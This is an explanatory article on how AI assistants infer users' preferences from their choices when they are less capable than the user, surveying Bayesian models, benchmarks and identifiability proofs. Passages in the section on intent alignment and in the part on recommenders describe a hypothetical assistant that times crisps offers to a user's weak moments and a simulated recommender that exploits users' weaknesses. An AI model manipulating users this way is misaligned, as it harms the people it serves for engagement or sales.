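# Inferring what a user really wants from what they do, when the assistant is less capable than the user

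## What is the problem, and in what ways can the assistant be the weaker party?

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. Recommender systems, the programs that decide which video or product to show next, rely on it. So does any AI assistant that acts on someone's behalf, because people rarely spell out their instructions in full. If someone asks for "the usual", the assistant has to work out what that means from their earlier choices. Those choices are an imperfect guide, because people make mistakes, repeat habits they no longer care for, and give in to cravings. They also do sensible things for reasons they never mention.

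Inferring what a user really wants from what they do is harder when the assistant is less capable than the user. The assistant is weaker if, in the matter at hand, it knows less, plans or models people less well, or can do less than the user. It cannot safely dismiss a puzzling choice as a mistake, because the choice may be a good one that it cannot understand.

Grocery shopping is a small-scale example of the problem, and assistants for it already exist. Uber launched Cart Assistant in February 2026. According to Axios' *Uber Eats rolls out AI assistant for grocery shopping* (2026), it turns a typed list or a photo into a basket, drawing on the customer's past orders. Instacart's *Meet Clementine* (2026) describes a similar assistant that responds to "order my usuals" by filling a cart from the customer's order history.

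Suppose an assistant does the weekly shop for a user. Several nights a week, towards midnight, she adds a large bag of crisps to the order, although she has told the assistant that she wants to eat better. Last Thursday she also added a bag of rice flour, which she had never bought before. It costs three times as much as her normal wheat flour and makes a worse cake. The assistant does not know that a friend with a wheat allergy is coming to dinner on Saturday.

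The two purchases look alike to the assistant because its model of her ranks both low. When a user's choice differs from what the model ranks as best for her, either the user or the model is wrong. With the crisps, it is probably the user, judged by her own standards, though she may not have meant her remark about eating better to cover crisps after a late shift. With the flour, it is the model. An assistant that always sides with the user will keep buying the crisps, while one that always sides with its model will replace the rice flour with wheat flour, which will save her a little money but make her friend ill.

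The model can also wrongly expect a pattern where there is none. *Vision* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on home assistants, separates ambiguity caused by too little data from ambiguity caused by real variation in what a person wants. A user who buys red apples one week and green the next may have no favourite for further questions to reveal. The paper also acknowledges that people decide on factors the assistant has no access to. It suggests that an assistant could explain that it has not observed what the user prefers "when guests are present", which is close to the flour case. The paper proposes this without an experiment, but the distinction matters in practice because one question would settle the flour case but would only annoy the user who buys both kinds of apple.

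### Preferences, and the numbers that stand for them

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. A utility function turns the ranking into numbers, with a higher number for each outcome the person prefers. People usually choose before they know how things will turn out, so what they do depends on their beliefs as well as their tastes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give the standard form of this idea, which comes from the statistician Leonard Savage:

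value of act x = Σ p(s) × u(x(s))

Here s ranges over the possible states of the world, p(s) is the probability the person assigns to s, and u(x(s)) is the utility of the act's outcome in s.

The formula explains how two parties can want exactly the same thing and still choose differently. In a made-up example, Saturday's cake has a utility of 10 if it is good and everyone can eat it, 8 if it is made with rice flour, which is more expensive and crumblier, and −100 if a guest has an allergic reaction. Judging from dinners in general, the assistant puts the chance of a wheat allergy at the table at one in a thousand. It calculates the expected utility of wheat flour as 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−100), or 9.89, and so prefers it to rice flour at 8. The user knows that a guest has the allergy, so for her wheat flour is worth −100 and rice flour is the better choice. She and the assistant agree on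 every utility and differ only in the probability p.

People don't always have a complete ranking of their options, either. Someone who cannot compare cheap eggs with eggs from better-kept hens, but has to buy one or the other, may choose differently from week to week. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an observer who assumes a complete ranking will mistake her inability to compare the two for irrationality.

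Even where a ranking exists, "preference" can mean several things, and they can conflict. Her revealed preference is the ranking her choices imply, which at midnight puts crisps above no crisps. Her stated preference is what she says she wants when asked, which is to eat better. Her reflective preference is what she would endorse wanting after calm and informed thought, which philosophers define in competing ways. A craving is a strong momentary want that she would not endorse on reflection.

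Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that neither statements nor choices are an adequate guide to what people want. People often do not say what they really want. Inferring preferences from choices assumes that people choose rationally, but irrelevant changes in how a shop or website lays out the options can alter what they pick. Companies have had to rely on one or the other anyway. Netflix started with customers' DVD ratings, which are stated preferences, and later based its recommendations on engagement and then on retention, because those served the business better. Instacart, a grocery app, has both kinds of evidence, since it has customers' order histories and a settings page where they enter their dietary choices.

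These preferences conflict over the crisps but agree on the flour. She bought the flour, would say that she wanted it, and would still want it after an evening's reflection. The assistant can't explain the purchase because it doesn't know about the friend, so better theories of what she "really" wants would not help it much here.

### Four capability gaps

A capability gap is a difference between user and assistant in what they know, how well they plan, how well they model other people, or what they have the power to do. Each can make a user's good choice look bad to the assistant, but in a different way.

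In the flour example, the assistant lacks knowledge of the situation. It could reason perfectly and still misjudge what the user wants, because the user knows a deciding fact that isn't in the order history.

The assistant can be worse at planning than the user even when it has all the relevant facts. Suppose a user who lives alone buys a whole chicken and some leeks. She plans to roast the chicken on Sunday, use the leftovers in sandwiches on Monday, and make stock for a leek soup on Wednesday. An assistant that scores one meal at a time may know about the chicken, the leeks and her calendar, but still wrongly conclude that she bought too much meat.

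The assistant may also be worse than the user at modeling people. It may have a record that another of her friends has stopped drinking. If its model of people is crude, it will take this as a reason to add some lemonade to the order, and will assume she forgot the wine when she orders none for anyone. She left the wine off because she can tell how he would feel with an open bottle in front of him all evening.

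Power to act is the least obvious of the four. The user leaves tomatoes off the order because she can walk to the market and pick ripe ones. The assistant can only order from the shop. If it assumes she has no other options either, it mistakes the missing ingredient for an error and adds tomatoes to the order.

Whether an assistant is weaker or stronger than the user depends on the decision, and a single weekly shop may include decisions of both kinds. The same assistant can compare the price of every yoghurt in the shop in a second, which the shopper cannot do, and have no information about Saturday.

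### Trying to help, and being good at it

An assistant with any of these gaps can still have the right aim. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called a system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its user wants it to do. "Trying" here refers to what the system's choices are directed at, and need not imply feelings or a conscious purpose. Competence is how well those choices achieve that aim.

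An assistant can have either intent alignment or competence without the other. The assistant that swaps the rice flour to save its user money is intent aligned but badly mistaken. An assistant designed to make baskets as large as possible might predict the midnight crisps purchase to the minute and show her the crisps just as her resolve gives out. This assistant is competent but directed at something other than what she wants. More information about her life would improve the first assistant but make the second worse for her, because it could use that information to sell her more.

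Benavoli and colleagues formalize the intent-aligned case as an assistance game, in which the user and assistant share one utility function that only the user knows at the start. The assistant's sole objective is to satisfy the user's preferences, and its ultimate source of information about them is what the user does. An assistant that follows these rules is intent aligned by construction, but it can still make mistakes.

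The definition of intent alignment rules out the basket-maximiser, but it does not specify which of the user's preferences the assistant should serve. In the crisps example, "what the user wants" might mean what she wants at midnight or what she would endorse the next morning, and an assistant could sincerely aim at either.

### Where assistants are still the weaker party in late 2026

Many AI assistants are still less capable than their users, even though leading models now outperform most people at many tasks.

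Household robots are the clearest example of a weaker assistant, because they are less able than their users to carry out tasks. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a survey of what robots can do, finds that laundry folding and tidying are closest to real use in homes. Cooking has the widest gap between demonstrations and the full task. Robots have grilled meat and made a sandwich, but none has attempted a complete recipe such as pasta or a salad. Robots are also two to ten times slower than people at household work, though Epoch AI notes that this matters less if the owner is out. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes a commercial pilot in San Francisco, open to 1,000 households, in which a humanoid robot vacuums, wipes counters and takes out the rubbish for $30 an hour. The article concludes that such robots are "not quite" ready.

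This gap is closing fast. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes how OpenAI's Astra, a language model not designed for physical work, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm. The article also warns that doing a task once is far easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years, especially in a greasy kitchen. A robot controlled by Astra could know more chemistry than its owner but be worse at judging how to clean a pan.

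Assistants that run on the user's own phone or other device are limited in a different way, by what the device can run. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes one that has to decide when to speak up. It first learns the general structure of people's preferences from conversations with users simulated by a language model, then adjusts to its actual user on the device from light feedback. It therefore doesn't need real users' logs, but its initial picture of the user is an average of the simulated ones.

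Recommenders are very good at one task, so it is easy to overlook how weak they are outside it. A video recommender, for example, has no information about its user's exam the next morning. A simulation by Gorman and Armstrong suggests that such a narrow system can still do harm. Their recommender picks one video a day out of 1,000, and its only goal is to get the user to watch to the end. Users are scored on a scale where 0 means that they did something else with the time. With a version that used information about both their preferences and their weaknesses, they scored about −2.4 per day. With a version that picked the video they would like best, they scored about +3. The sizes of these effects depend on a scoring rule that Gorman and Armstrong chose, so the simulation shows that the harm is possible but gives little evidence of how large it is in practice.

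The widest class of weaker assistants is those that lack their user's private knowledge, which includes even the leading models. Sometimes they lack it for commercial reasons. Shoppers can reach Instacart through ChatGPT, but Instacart's chief commercial officer, Ryan Hamburger, says in Modern Retail's *Instacart launches custom AI assistants for retailers, and its own* that the company does not share the same level of data with OpenAI as with its own assistant. A shopper who uses ChatGPT may get a very strong model that has seen less of her order history than Instacart's own assistant has.

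More often nobody recorded the fact at all. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on 130 incomplete requests on a simulated iPhone, with a log of 3,051 past events in the life of one invented user. The agent could infer some missing details from the log, like the user's regular restaurant, but could get others only by asking, like the size of tonight's party. The friend's allergy is of the second kind. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required actions but got only 47.7% of the tasks entirely right. Qwen 3.8-27B, a smaller model with 27 billion parameters, got 26.2% of them entirely right.

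Much of the shortfall came from not asking. Opus 5 drew out only about 44% of the details it could learn only by asking. Giving agents more of the log helped them with what they could infer but hardly changed their results on the rest. Adding a step that made the agent look for gaps and ask the user about them before it started did help. With that step, another of the models, Claude Sonnet 5, went from succeeding on 39.2% of tasks to 53.8%. It carried out the actions no better than before, so the gain came from what it had learned about the user. The step also led to many needless questions.

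These rates probably overstate how often a real user would see failures, because Ning and colleagues chose hidden answers that differed, where they could, from what the app had already filled in. A more capable model would not have had the missing details either. It could only have been better at noticing the gap, and noticing was not always enough, since Qwen often considered in its written reasoning whether to ask and then guessed.

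## How does an assistant work back from choices to wants, and how well do current models do it?

An assistant with a user's order history has to turn it into a ranking of what the user likes. Economists worked on this problem long before such assistants existed. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that they define a shopper's preferences by what she buys instead of guessing at what goes on in her mind. If she takes basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she has revealed that she prefers A.

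### When choices form a ranking

A shopper's purchases can be turned into a ranking of her preferences only if they are consistent. Samuelson's condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that a shopper who picks A when she could afford B never picks B when she could afford A.

Suppose apples cost £1 and pears £2, and a user buys two apples and three pears for £8. Three apples and two pears would have cost £7, so she has revealed that she prefers the basket she bought. The next week the prices swap. She now buys three apples and two pears for £8, although two apples and three pears would have cost £7. Her choices rank each basket above the other, which no utility function can do. Perhaps her tastes changed, or she made a mistake, or something other than the fruit mattered to her.

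The weak axiom compares baskets two at a time, so it can miss a circle in which she reveals that she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that if, and only if, a finite list of purchases contains no circles of any length, there is a utility function that rises as she gets more of the goods and that every purchase on the list maximises.

Afriat's theorem is less help to an assistant than it sounds. It guarantees that some utility function fits a user's consistent choices, but usually many do, and they can disagree about baskets she has never been offered. A user can also choose consistently without approving of her choices, as when she buys crisps every midnight and regrets it every morning. And the consistency test is all or nothing, so a shopper who once taps the wrong yoghurt can fail it after years of sensible shopping.

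### Allowing for mistakes

To cope with the wrong yoghurt, the assistant needs an error model, an assumption about how choices depart from what the person wants. The usual one is the noisy-choice rule:

P(a) = exp(λ × u(a)) / Σ exp(λ × u(b))

Here u(a) is the utility of option a, and the sum runs over every option b on offer. The reliability λ sets how closely choices follow utility. At λ = 0 the user picks at random, and at a very large λ she always takes the best option, like Samuelson's shopper. In between, she makes small mistakes often and large ones rarely, because the choice probabilities depend only on differences in utility. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) use this rule for a flight-booking assistant in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) explain in *From Weights to Words* that the two-option version is also standard in training language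 models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better.

The rule predicts choices from wants, so the assistant uses Bayes' rule to infer wants from choices. It starts with several candidate utility functions and a probability for each. After the user makes a choice, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that a user with that utility function would have made it, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

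Take a user who cares either about price or about flight time, and an assistant that starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. One flight is cheap and the other is fast. The flight she prefers has utility 1 and the other 0. If the assistant assumes λ = 2, it expects a price-minded user to book the cheap flight with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88, and a time-minded user to book it by mistake with probability 0.12. She books the cheap flight. The assistant's belief in "price" becomes

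0.5 × 0.88 / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

A second cheap booking raises it to 0.98. An assistant that assumed λ = 0.5 would have reached only 0.73 after the same two bookings.

| Assumed λ | Belief in "price" after 1 cheap booking | After 2 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

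Because the bookings are the same in every row, only the assumed reliability affects how fast the assistant becomes sure. Assuming too high a λ can make it confident and wrong. If the user's true λ is 0.5 and she cares about time, she will still book the cheap flight 38% of the time, and will do so twice in a row about one time in seven. After those two bookings, an assistant that assumes λ = 2 will be 98% sure of the opposite of what she wants. Assuming too low a λ only makes the assistant slower to learn. At λ = 0.5, it needs eight cheap bookings in a row to reach 98%.

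A mixed record can be a sign that the assistant's assumptions are wrong. Under this rule a cheap booking and a fast one cancel out, so at λ = 2 seven cheap bookings and five fast ones leave the assistant as sure of "price" as two cheap ones alone did. But a price-minded user with λ = 2 would typically book the cheap flight ten or eleven times out of twelve. Booking it only seven times suggests that λ is lower, or that neither candidate describes her. The assistant can also treat λ as unknown and estimate it from her choices, though this may fail if her mistakes don't follow the noisy-choice rule at all.

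A language model's predictions about people imply a value of λ, even though the model has no explicit setting for it. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems, such as whether to take $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the option that pays more on average, while people's actual choices correlated at 0.48. In a second test, the models had to infer a person's likes from a choice. GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.95 with those of a model that assumes people choose rationally, and at 0.97 with those of human judges, so people seem to overrate each other's rationality in the same way.

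These models are from 2024, but the more capable ones generally assumed that people were more rational than the less capable ones did, which is a reason to doubt that the problem will go away by itself. An assistant that overestimates its user's rationality in this way will become sure of what the user wants too quickly.

### Options that differ in many ways

The two flights in the example differ in one respect that matters, but real options differ in hundreds, so one choice does not show which differences counted. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. A person would guess that small classes had something to do with it, not that the student likes names near the start of the alphabet. A standard statistical model lacks this common sense and treats every difference as an equally plausible reason.

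Their remedy is to get the common sense from a language model. The language model lists reasons someone might have for picking each option, then condenses them into a short list of named dimensions, such as a film's emotional depth. The preference model can then use only those dimensions to explain choices. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, this improved predictions of choices the model had not seen. The method can also state its inferences in words after each choice and let the person correct them, which improved the predictions further.

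An assistant can also learn from what people say while choosing. Someone who asks for "the JetBlue flight" could have called the same flight "the expensive one", which suggests that the airline mattered more than the price. Lin and colleagues built a model on the assumption that people choose their words partly to get a particular flight booked and partly to describe their tastes. They collected 2,568 messages from 813 games in which one person booked flights for another. Their model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that used the words only to identify the flight. A weaker assistant can get this gain without asking the user for anything more, since the user has already typed the sentence.

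### From single choices to sequences

Many choices make sense only as part of a plan. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, infers the reward function that would explain a whole series of actions. It uses the same reasoning as the flight example, except that the assistant scores an action by everything it leads to, not only by its immediate result.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) represents this score as Q(s, a), the expected utility of taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on. For each candidate reward function, the assistant solves the planning problem to get Q, puts Q in place of u in the noisy-choice rule, and multiplies the probabilities of the actions it saw. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each candidate is given those actions.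 This takes a lot of computation because the assistant has to repeat the planning step for every candidate.

The shopper who bought a whole chicken for three meals shows what the change does. Suppose Sunday's roast is worth 3 to her, the sandwiches and the soup are worth 2 each, and a pack of chicken breasts would have made a Sunday dinner worth 4 and no later meals. If only Sunday counts, the whole chicken scores 3 and the breasts score 4, so at λ = 1 the noisy-choice rule gives her a 27% chance of buying the whole chicken. If meals through Wednesday count, the whole chicken scores 7 and the chance rises to 95%, even though her tastes are the same. An assistant that counts only Sunday gives the purchase a low probability, so it will infer that she likes roast chicken more than she does.

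Inferring a reward function is useful because it should carry over to situations the assistant has not seen, while a habit copied from past behaviour may not. *Social Contract AI* shows that what an assistant infers can also fail to carry over. An assistant watched simulated players split sums of money in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. It learned to match selfish and altruistic players accurately, but did much worse when the players divided grams of medicine, a currency missing from its training.

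### The flight experiments

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of how close language models come to this ideal without having Bayes' rule programmed into them. Their paper, *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, was published in Nature Communications in 2026.

In their task, a simulated user books flights through an assistant for five rounds. In each round, both see three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The assistant recommends one and then learns which one the user picked. The user has a fixed weight for each feature, from −1 for a strong preference for low values to 1 for a strong preference for high ones, and picks the flight with the highest weighted total. There are 624 possible users. After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, where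 random guessing would score 33%.

In one of their example rounds, the user chooses between a ten-hour flight with two stops for $100, a seven-hour flight with one stop for $370, and a non-stop flight of under four and a half hours for $750. A user who takes the non-stop flight may want a short journey or may hate changing planes. She may also like high prices, since some of the simulated users do. The assistant needs more rounds to tell these motives apart.

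For comparison, they built an ideal Bayesian assistant that starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely and updates its beliefs exactly. It scored 58% after one round and 81% after five. Even this ideal assistant falls short of 100% because five choices often aren't enough to determine four weights.

The off-the-shelf models did far worse. The best, Llama 3 70B, went from 45% after one round to 58% after five, the level the ideal assistant reached after one. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and GPT-4.1 Mini from 40% to 42%. Human volunteers who played the assistant for 48 of the users went from 39% to 47%. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor giving them 30 rounds instead of five made a meaningful difference. Google Research's summary of the work, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, explains that off-the-shelf models often fall back on rules of thumb, such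 as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small open models in two ways. One set of training examples showed an assistant that always recommended the flight the user went on to pick. The other showed the ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its wrong guesses. The table gives each model's accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

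| Model | Untrained | Trained on true answers | Trained on the ideal Bayesian's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

A model learns better from an ideal Bayesian's guesses, even though some are wrong, than from the right answers. In the first round, the assistant has no evidence about the user, so it can't predict the right answer. Training it to produce that answer teaches it nothing it can use, and may teach it to be confident for no reason. The ideal Bayesian's guess follows from the evidence so far, so the model can learn the rule behind it. Qiu and colleagues had expected much the same, that copying the guesses would teach a model to stay uncertain and to update on new evidence.

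The Bayesian-trained Gemma also became more sensitive to how much a choice reveals about the user's preferences. If two flights differ only in price, the user's choice is strong evidence about their price preference. If the flights differ in every feature, the choice gives only a little evidence about each one. The untrained Gemma showed no sign of this sensitivity.

#### Other tasks and real people

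The skill carried over to tasks that the models had not trained on. On a hotel task, with hotels described by price, rating, distance from the centre and amenities, Gemma's final accuracy was 37% untrained, 53% after training on correct flight answers, and 66% after training on the Bayesian's guesses. On a simulated web shop with real products and long descriptions, the figures were 54%, 61% and 73%. The three versions of Llama and Qwen ranked in the same order on both tasks, although Qwen's two trained versions were only three points apart on the web shop. Training directly on the web shop gave even higher accuracy. The transfer is useful mainly because nobody can write down an ideal Bayesian for a real shop, where there are too many possible preferences to list.

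Qiu and colleagues asked 500 real people to state their preferences and then pick flights from five sets of three. Every assistant that had done well with simulated users, including the ideal Bayesian, did noticeably worse with these participants because their choices did not always match their stated preferences. The untrained models did surprisingly well from the start but did not improve. Most people want cheap flights, so a model that predicts a cheap choice is often right without learning anything about the individual.

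The trained models also beat the ideal Bayesian assistant when the users are real people, and the worked example suggests why. Qiu and colleagues describe their Bayesian assistant as weighing each candidate by whether it is compatible with the user's choice, which comes close to assuming a very large λ. That assumption suits simulated users, who never make mistakes, but not real people. The language models had learned to imitate the assistant only roughly, which seems to have made them more tolerant of users' mistakes.

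Even the human version of this task is an easy case for a weaker assistant, because the assistant sees every feature of every flight that the user sees. It isn't missing any fact like the friend's wheat allergy, so the scores measure how well a model learns tastes when it has all the relevant facts.

### What the trained models hold inside

A model could imitate a Bayesian's recommendations without anything inside it resembling a belief about the user. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained, concentrating on Gemma 2 9B.

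The researchers first measured how often each version made the same recommendation as the ideal Bayesian assistant, rather than how often it matched the user's own pick. The Bayesian-trained version agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time, and the version trained on true answers agreed 69% of the time. The untrained version agreed close to one third of the time, which is chance. When the Bayesian-trained version disagreed, it gave the ideal assistant's second choice an average probability of 52%, against 17% for the last choice. The version trained on true answers spread its errors more evenly.

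Both trained versions were overconfident. They gave their chosen flights average probabilities of 74% and 72%, while the ideal Bayesian gave its top choice 46%.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then used probing, which means training a simple formula to read some quantity off a model's internal activations. They tried to read off what the ideal Bayesian would believe about the user's four weights after four rounds. From roughly the fifteenth of the model's 42 layers onwards, this worked fairly well for the Bayesian-trained version and less well for the version trained on true answers. The error was 0.25 for the first and 0.40 for the second, where 0 is a perfect match. For the untrained version, the formula did little better than assuming that every weight was equally likely.

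Finding a belief inside a model does not prove that the model uses it. To test this, researchers overwrote the belief, for instance making the model believe that the user strongly likes long flights, and checked whether its recommendation changed exactly when the ideal Bayesian's would have. A model that ignored the edit would score 0.50. The Bayesian-trained version scored 0.77, and the version trained on true answers scored 0.52. Random edits of the same size had almost no effect.

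They also fed the beliefs they had extracted into an exact calculation of the best flight. This raised agreement with the ideal by only 2 points, to 86%, for the Bayesian-trained version, but by 9 points, to 78%, for the other version. The other version had learned more about the user than its recommendations showed. Qiu and colleagues found something similar using only the models' answers. When they asked models to rate the user's preferences on a scale of 1 to 5 and calculated the best flight from those ratings, the results were generally better than the models' own recommendations. An assistant's direct answer may therefore not reflect everything it has learned about its user, and designers can recover some of the difference by asking it for the preferences and calculating the best option separately.

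The evidence that a model uses its beliefs is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where the overwriting worked less well, and for Qwen 2.5 7B, where it was near chance. Tsvilodub and colleagues also ran a test that bears on λ, in which they made some of the simulated user's choices random and checked how often the ideal Bayesian still found the flight that suited her true preferences. Its score fell from 81% to 68% with one random choice and to 42% with three. A few random choices can therefore undo most of what an assistant gains from careful updating if it doesn't expect them.

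All of the training results come from open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which were already small when Qiu and colleagues used them. The larger models they tested without training are now old too. The experiments show that the skill can be taught, but they give little evidence of how much of it the strongest models of late 2026 already have.

### Newer models and messier evidence

Larger models are better at part of this task. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, a series of 50 film ratings by one user and descriptions of four types of viewer. The models had to identify the user's type and predict how she would rate another film. The titles were hidden, so the models couldn't use general knowledge about films. Larger models identified the type more accurately. On a scale where 0 means perfect agreement with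 an exact Bayesian calculation and 100 means none, Llama's error fell from 61 at 3 billion parameters to 45 at 70 billion.

Their predictions of the next rating did not improve to match. Llama's error in these predictions rose from 28 to 53 as the model grew. Some gap was inevitable because the exact calculation used fuller information about each type than the models had, but that doesn't explain why the gap widened. In a separate test with biased coins, the larger models' estimates often moved too far towards 0 or 1 as they saw more flips, while the smaller models' estimates tended to stay too close to the middle. A large model that learns who its user is but draws too strong a conclusion from it has the same weakness as an assistant with too high a λ.

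For frontier models, the best evidence comes from phone and web tasks. In the iPhone benchmark by Ning and colleagues, the seven agents got between 62.1% (Qwen 3.8-27B) and 76.3% (Claude Opus 5) of the inferable details right. These scores are well above what the untrained models managed with flights, but the two tasks are hard to compare. Human experts had reviewed the phone log and edited it wherever the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed. Opus 5 still missed about a quarter of the preferences in this edited log.

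Agents sometimes failed because they didn't notice there was anything to infer, and sometimes because they misread the log. They also did worse when the user's tastes had changed, as with a traveller who had booked window seats for years but aisle seats in recent months. An assistant that counts every past choice equally will keep booking window seats. Only ten of the 130 tasks involved changed tastes, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but earlier benchmarks found similar problems. *P-ContextBench* (2026) cites one in which leading models struggled with shifting preferences even when users had stated them outright.

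Qwen 3.8-27B got 35% of the inferable details right with no history and 63% with the 50 most relevant events. Giving it the full log did not improve accuracy further.

*AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest scores. It tested agents on 480 tasks in a web shop, a discussion forum and a map service, using recordings of what the user had done there before. For example, a user whose earlier searches showed that she cycles might ask the agent to estimate the travel time between two places. The best agent, built on Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded on 15.6% of tasks with the recordings, 7.7% without them, and 82.9% when told the relevant preference outright.

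The 15.6% is a score for a chain of systems, so it doesn't show that frontier models can barely infer preferences from behaviour. The agents did not study the recordings themselves. A retrieval program picked out two recordings, and a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, looked at the screenshots and wrote a short summary of the user's preference for the agent to follow. The small model may well be the weakest part of that chain. It was possible to infer the preferences from the recordings, since two people who looked at 60 of the raw recordings named the right preference 86% of the time on average.

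The score is also low because an agent can work out that its user cycles and still fail to operate the map. Shin and colleagues had a language model judge whether each agent's behaviour fitted the user's preference, and every agent's behaviour was judged to fit more often than the agent completed the task. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 30% and 12%.

Edits are richer evidence than choices because they show which part of a draft the user disliked. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), a model summarises an article, the user revises the summary, and the model lists the preferences it infers from what the user changed or left alone. It then follows that list when it writes the next summary.

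The changes a user doesn't make are unreliable evidence of what she wants. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) distinguishes a strong user, who corrects everything she dislikes, from a weak one, who corrects only some of it each time. A busy person who wants summaries that are short, informal and free of jargon may cut the length but leave the jargon in. If the assistant treats her as a strong user, it will wrongly conclude that she likes jargon.

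## Can behaviour alone settle what the user wants?

A busy reader who leaves the jargon in a summary and a reader who likes jargon can make the same edits. To tell them apart, the assistant would have to know how each decides what to correct, which the edits do not show. Every choice has this problem because it depends on both what a person wants and how she decides to act on it. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour cannot settle what a person wants without some assumption about how she plans.

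### Three explanations of one shopper

Their model splits a person into a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives a number to every action in every situation. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which is a list of what the person does in every situation. The planner includes the person's skill, biases and slips. The observer already knows the person's policy π perfectly and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it, so that p(R) = π.

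Any reward function R can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour π, because a planner could ignore R and always output π.

Suppose a shopper always buys yoghurt and never olives. Mindermann and Armstrong describe three pairs that would fit her, or anyone else:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Rational shopper | Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
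| Contrary shopper | Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent shopper | Does the same thing whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything |

All three explanations predict the same purchases for the rest of her life, so no future purchase can count against any of them. But they imply different ways to help her. An assistant should buy yoghurt if she is rational and olives if she is contrary, while nothing it buys will matter to her if she is indifferent.

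The contrary shopper illustrates a general trick. For any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour, we can reverse the sign of every reward and swap the planner for one that plans for the opposite of the reward function it is given. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. By this measure, the three odd explanations are about as simple as any that fit the data can be. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, and each of the three contains only the policy plus a few lines of code.

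The explanation of the user's behaviour that people would endorse is probably longer. It would have to include details such as how much seeing an irrelevant number changes the price she will pay, and why the change is larger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to identify which of her habits are mistakes, but people from different cultures disagree about that, and individuals change their minds. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that this explanation is longer, but they could not prove it without a formal definition of a reasonable explanation, which would come close to solving the whole problem.

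Favouring the simplest explanation would fail even if the conjecture were wrong. Reversing both signs adds almost nothing to a program's length, so a preference for short programs can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. The only way around this is to choose a contrived programming language in which the right answer can be written very briefly, but the designer would have to know the right answer first.

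Behaviour cannot reveal whether every utility has been doubled, but this is harmless because the ranking of options stays the same. Other gaps in what behaviour reveals close when the observer sees the person in new circumstances. The planner problem is not harmless, and it remains even after such observations. Using an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Mindermann and Armstrong show that whatever the assistant does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function it cannot rule out.

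Economists face a version of the same problem. In their models, a person's choices depend on her rewards, how much she discounts the future, and her beliefs about what each action leads to. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone do not determine all three, so a model can fit behaviour perfectly and still have the wrong rewards. Its predictions may then fail when circumstances change, although some kinds of prediction remain accurate. Outside knowledge helps separate these factors. For example, if the observer can assume that a player wants to win the game, her choices become evidence about her beliefs.

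*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of why a longer record may not help. Suppose two possible users would leave identical records but need different actions, like the two readers of jargon. A rule based only on the record must treat them the same way. If it picks the right action for one of them 70% of the time, it can be right for the other at most 30% of the time. It is therefore right at most half the time for at least one of them, however long the record is.

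Asking the user whether she likes the jargon would separate the two readers if her answer were reliable, but reliability is also an assumption about the planner. A thoroughly contrary user would also give the opposite of the true answer.

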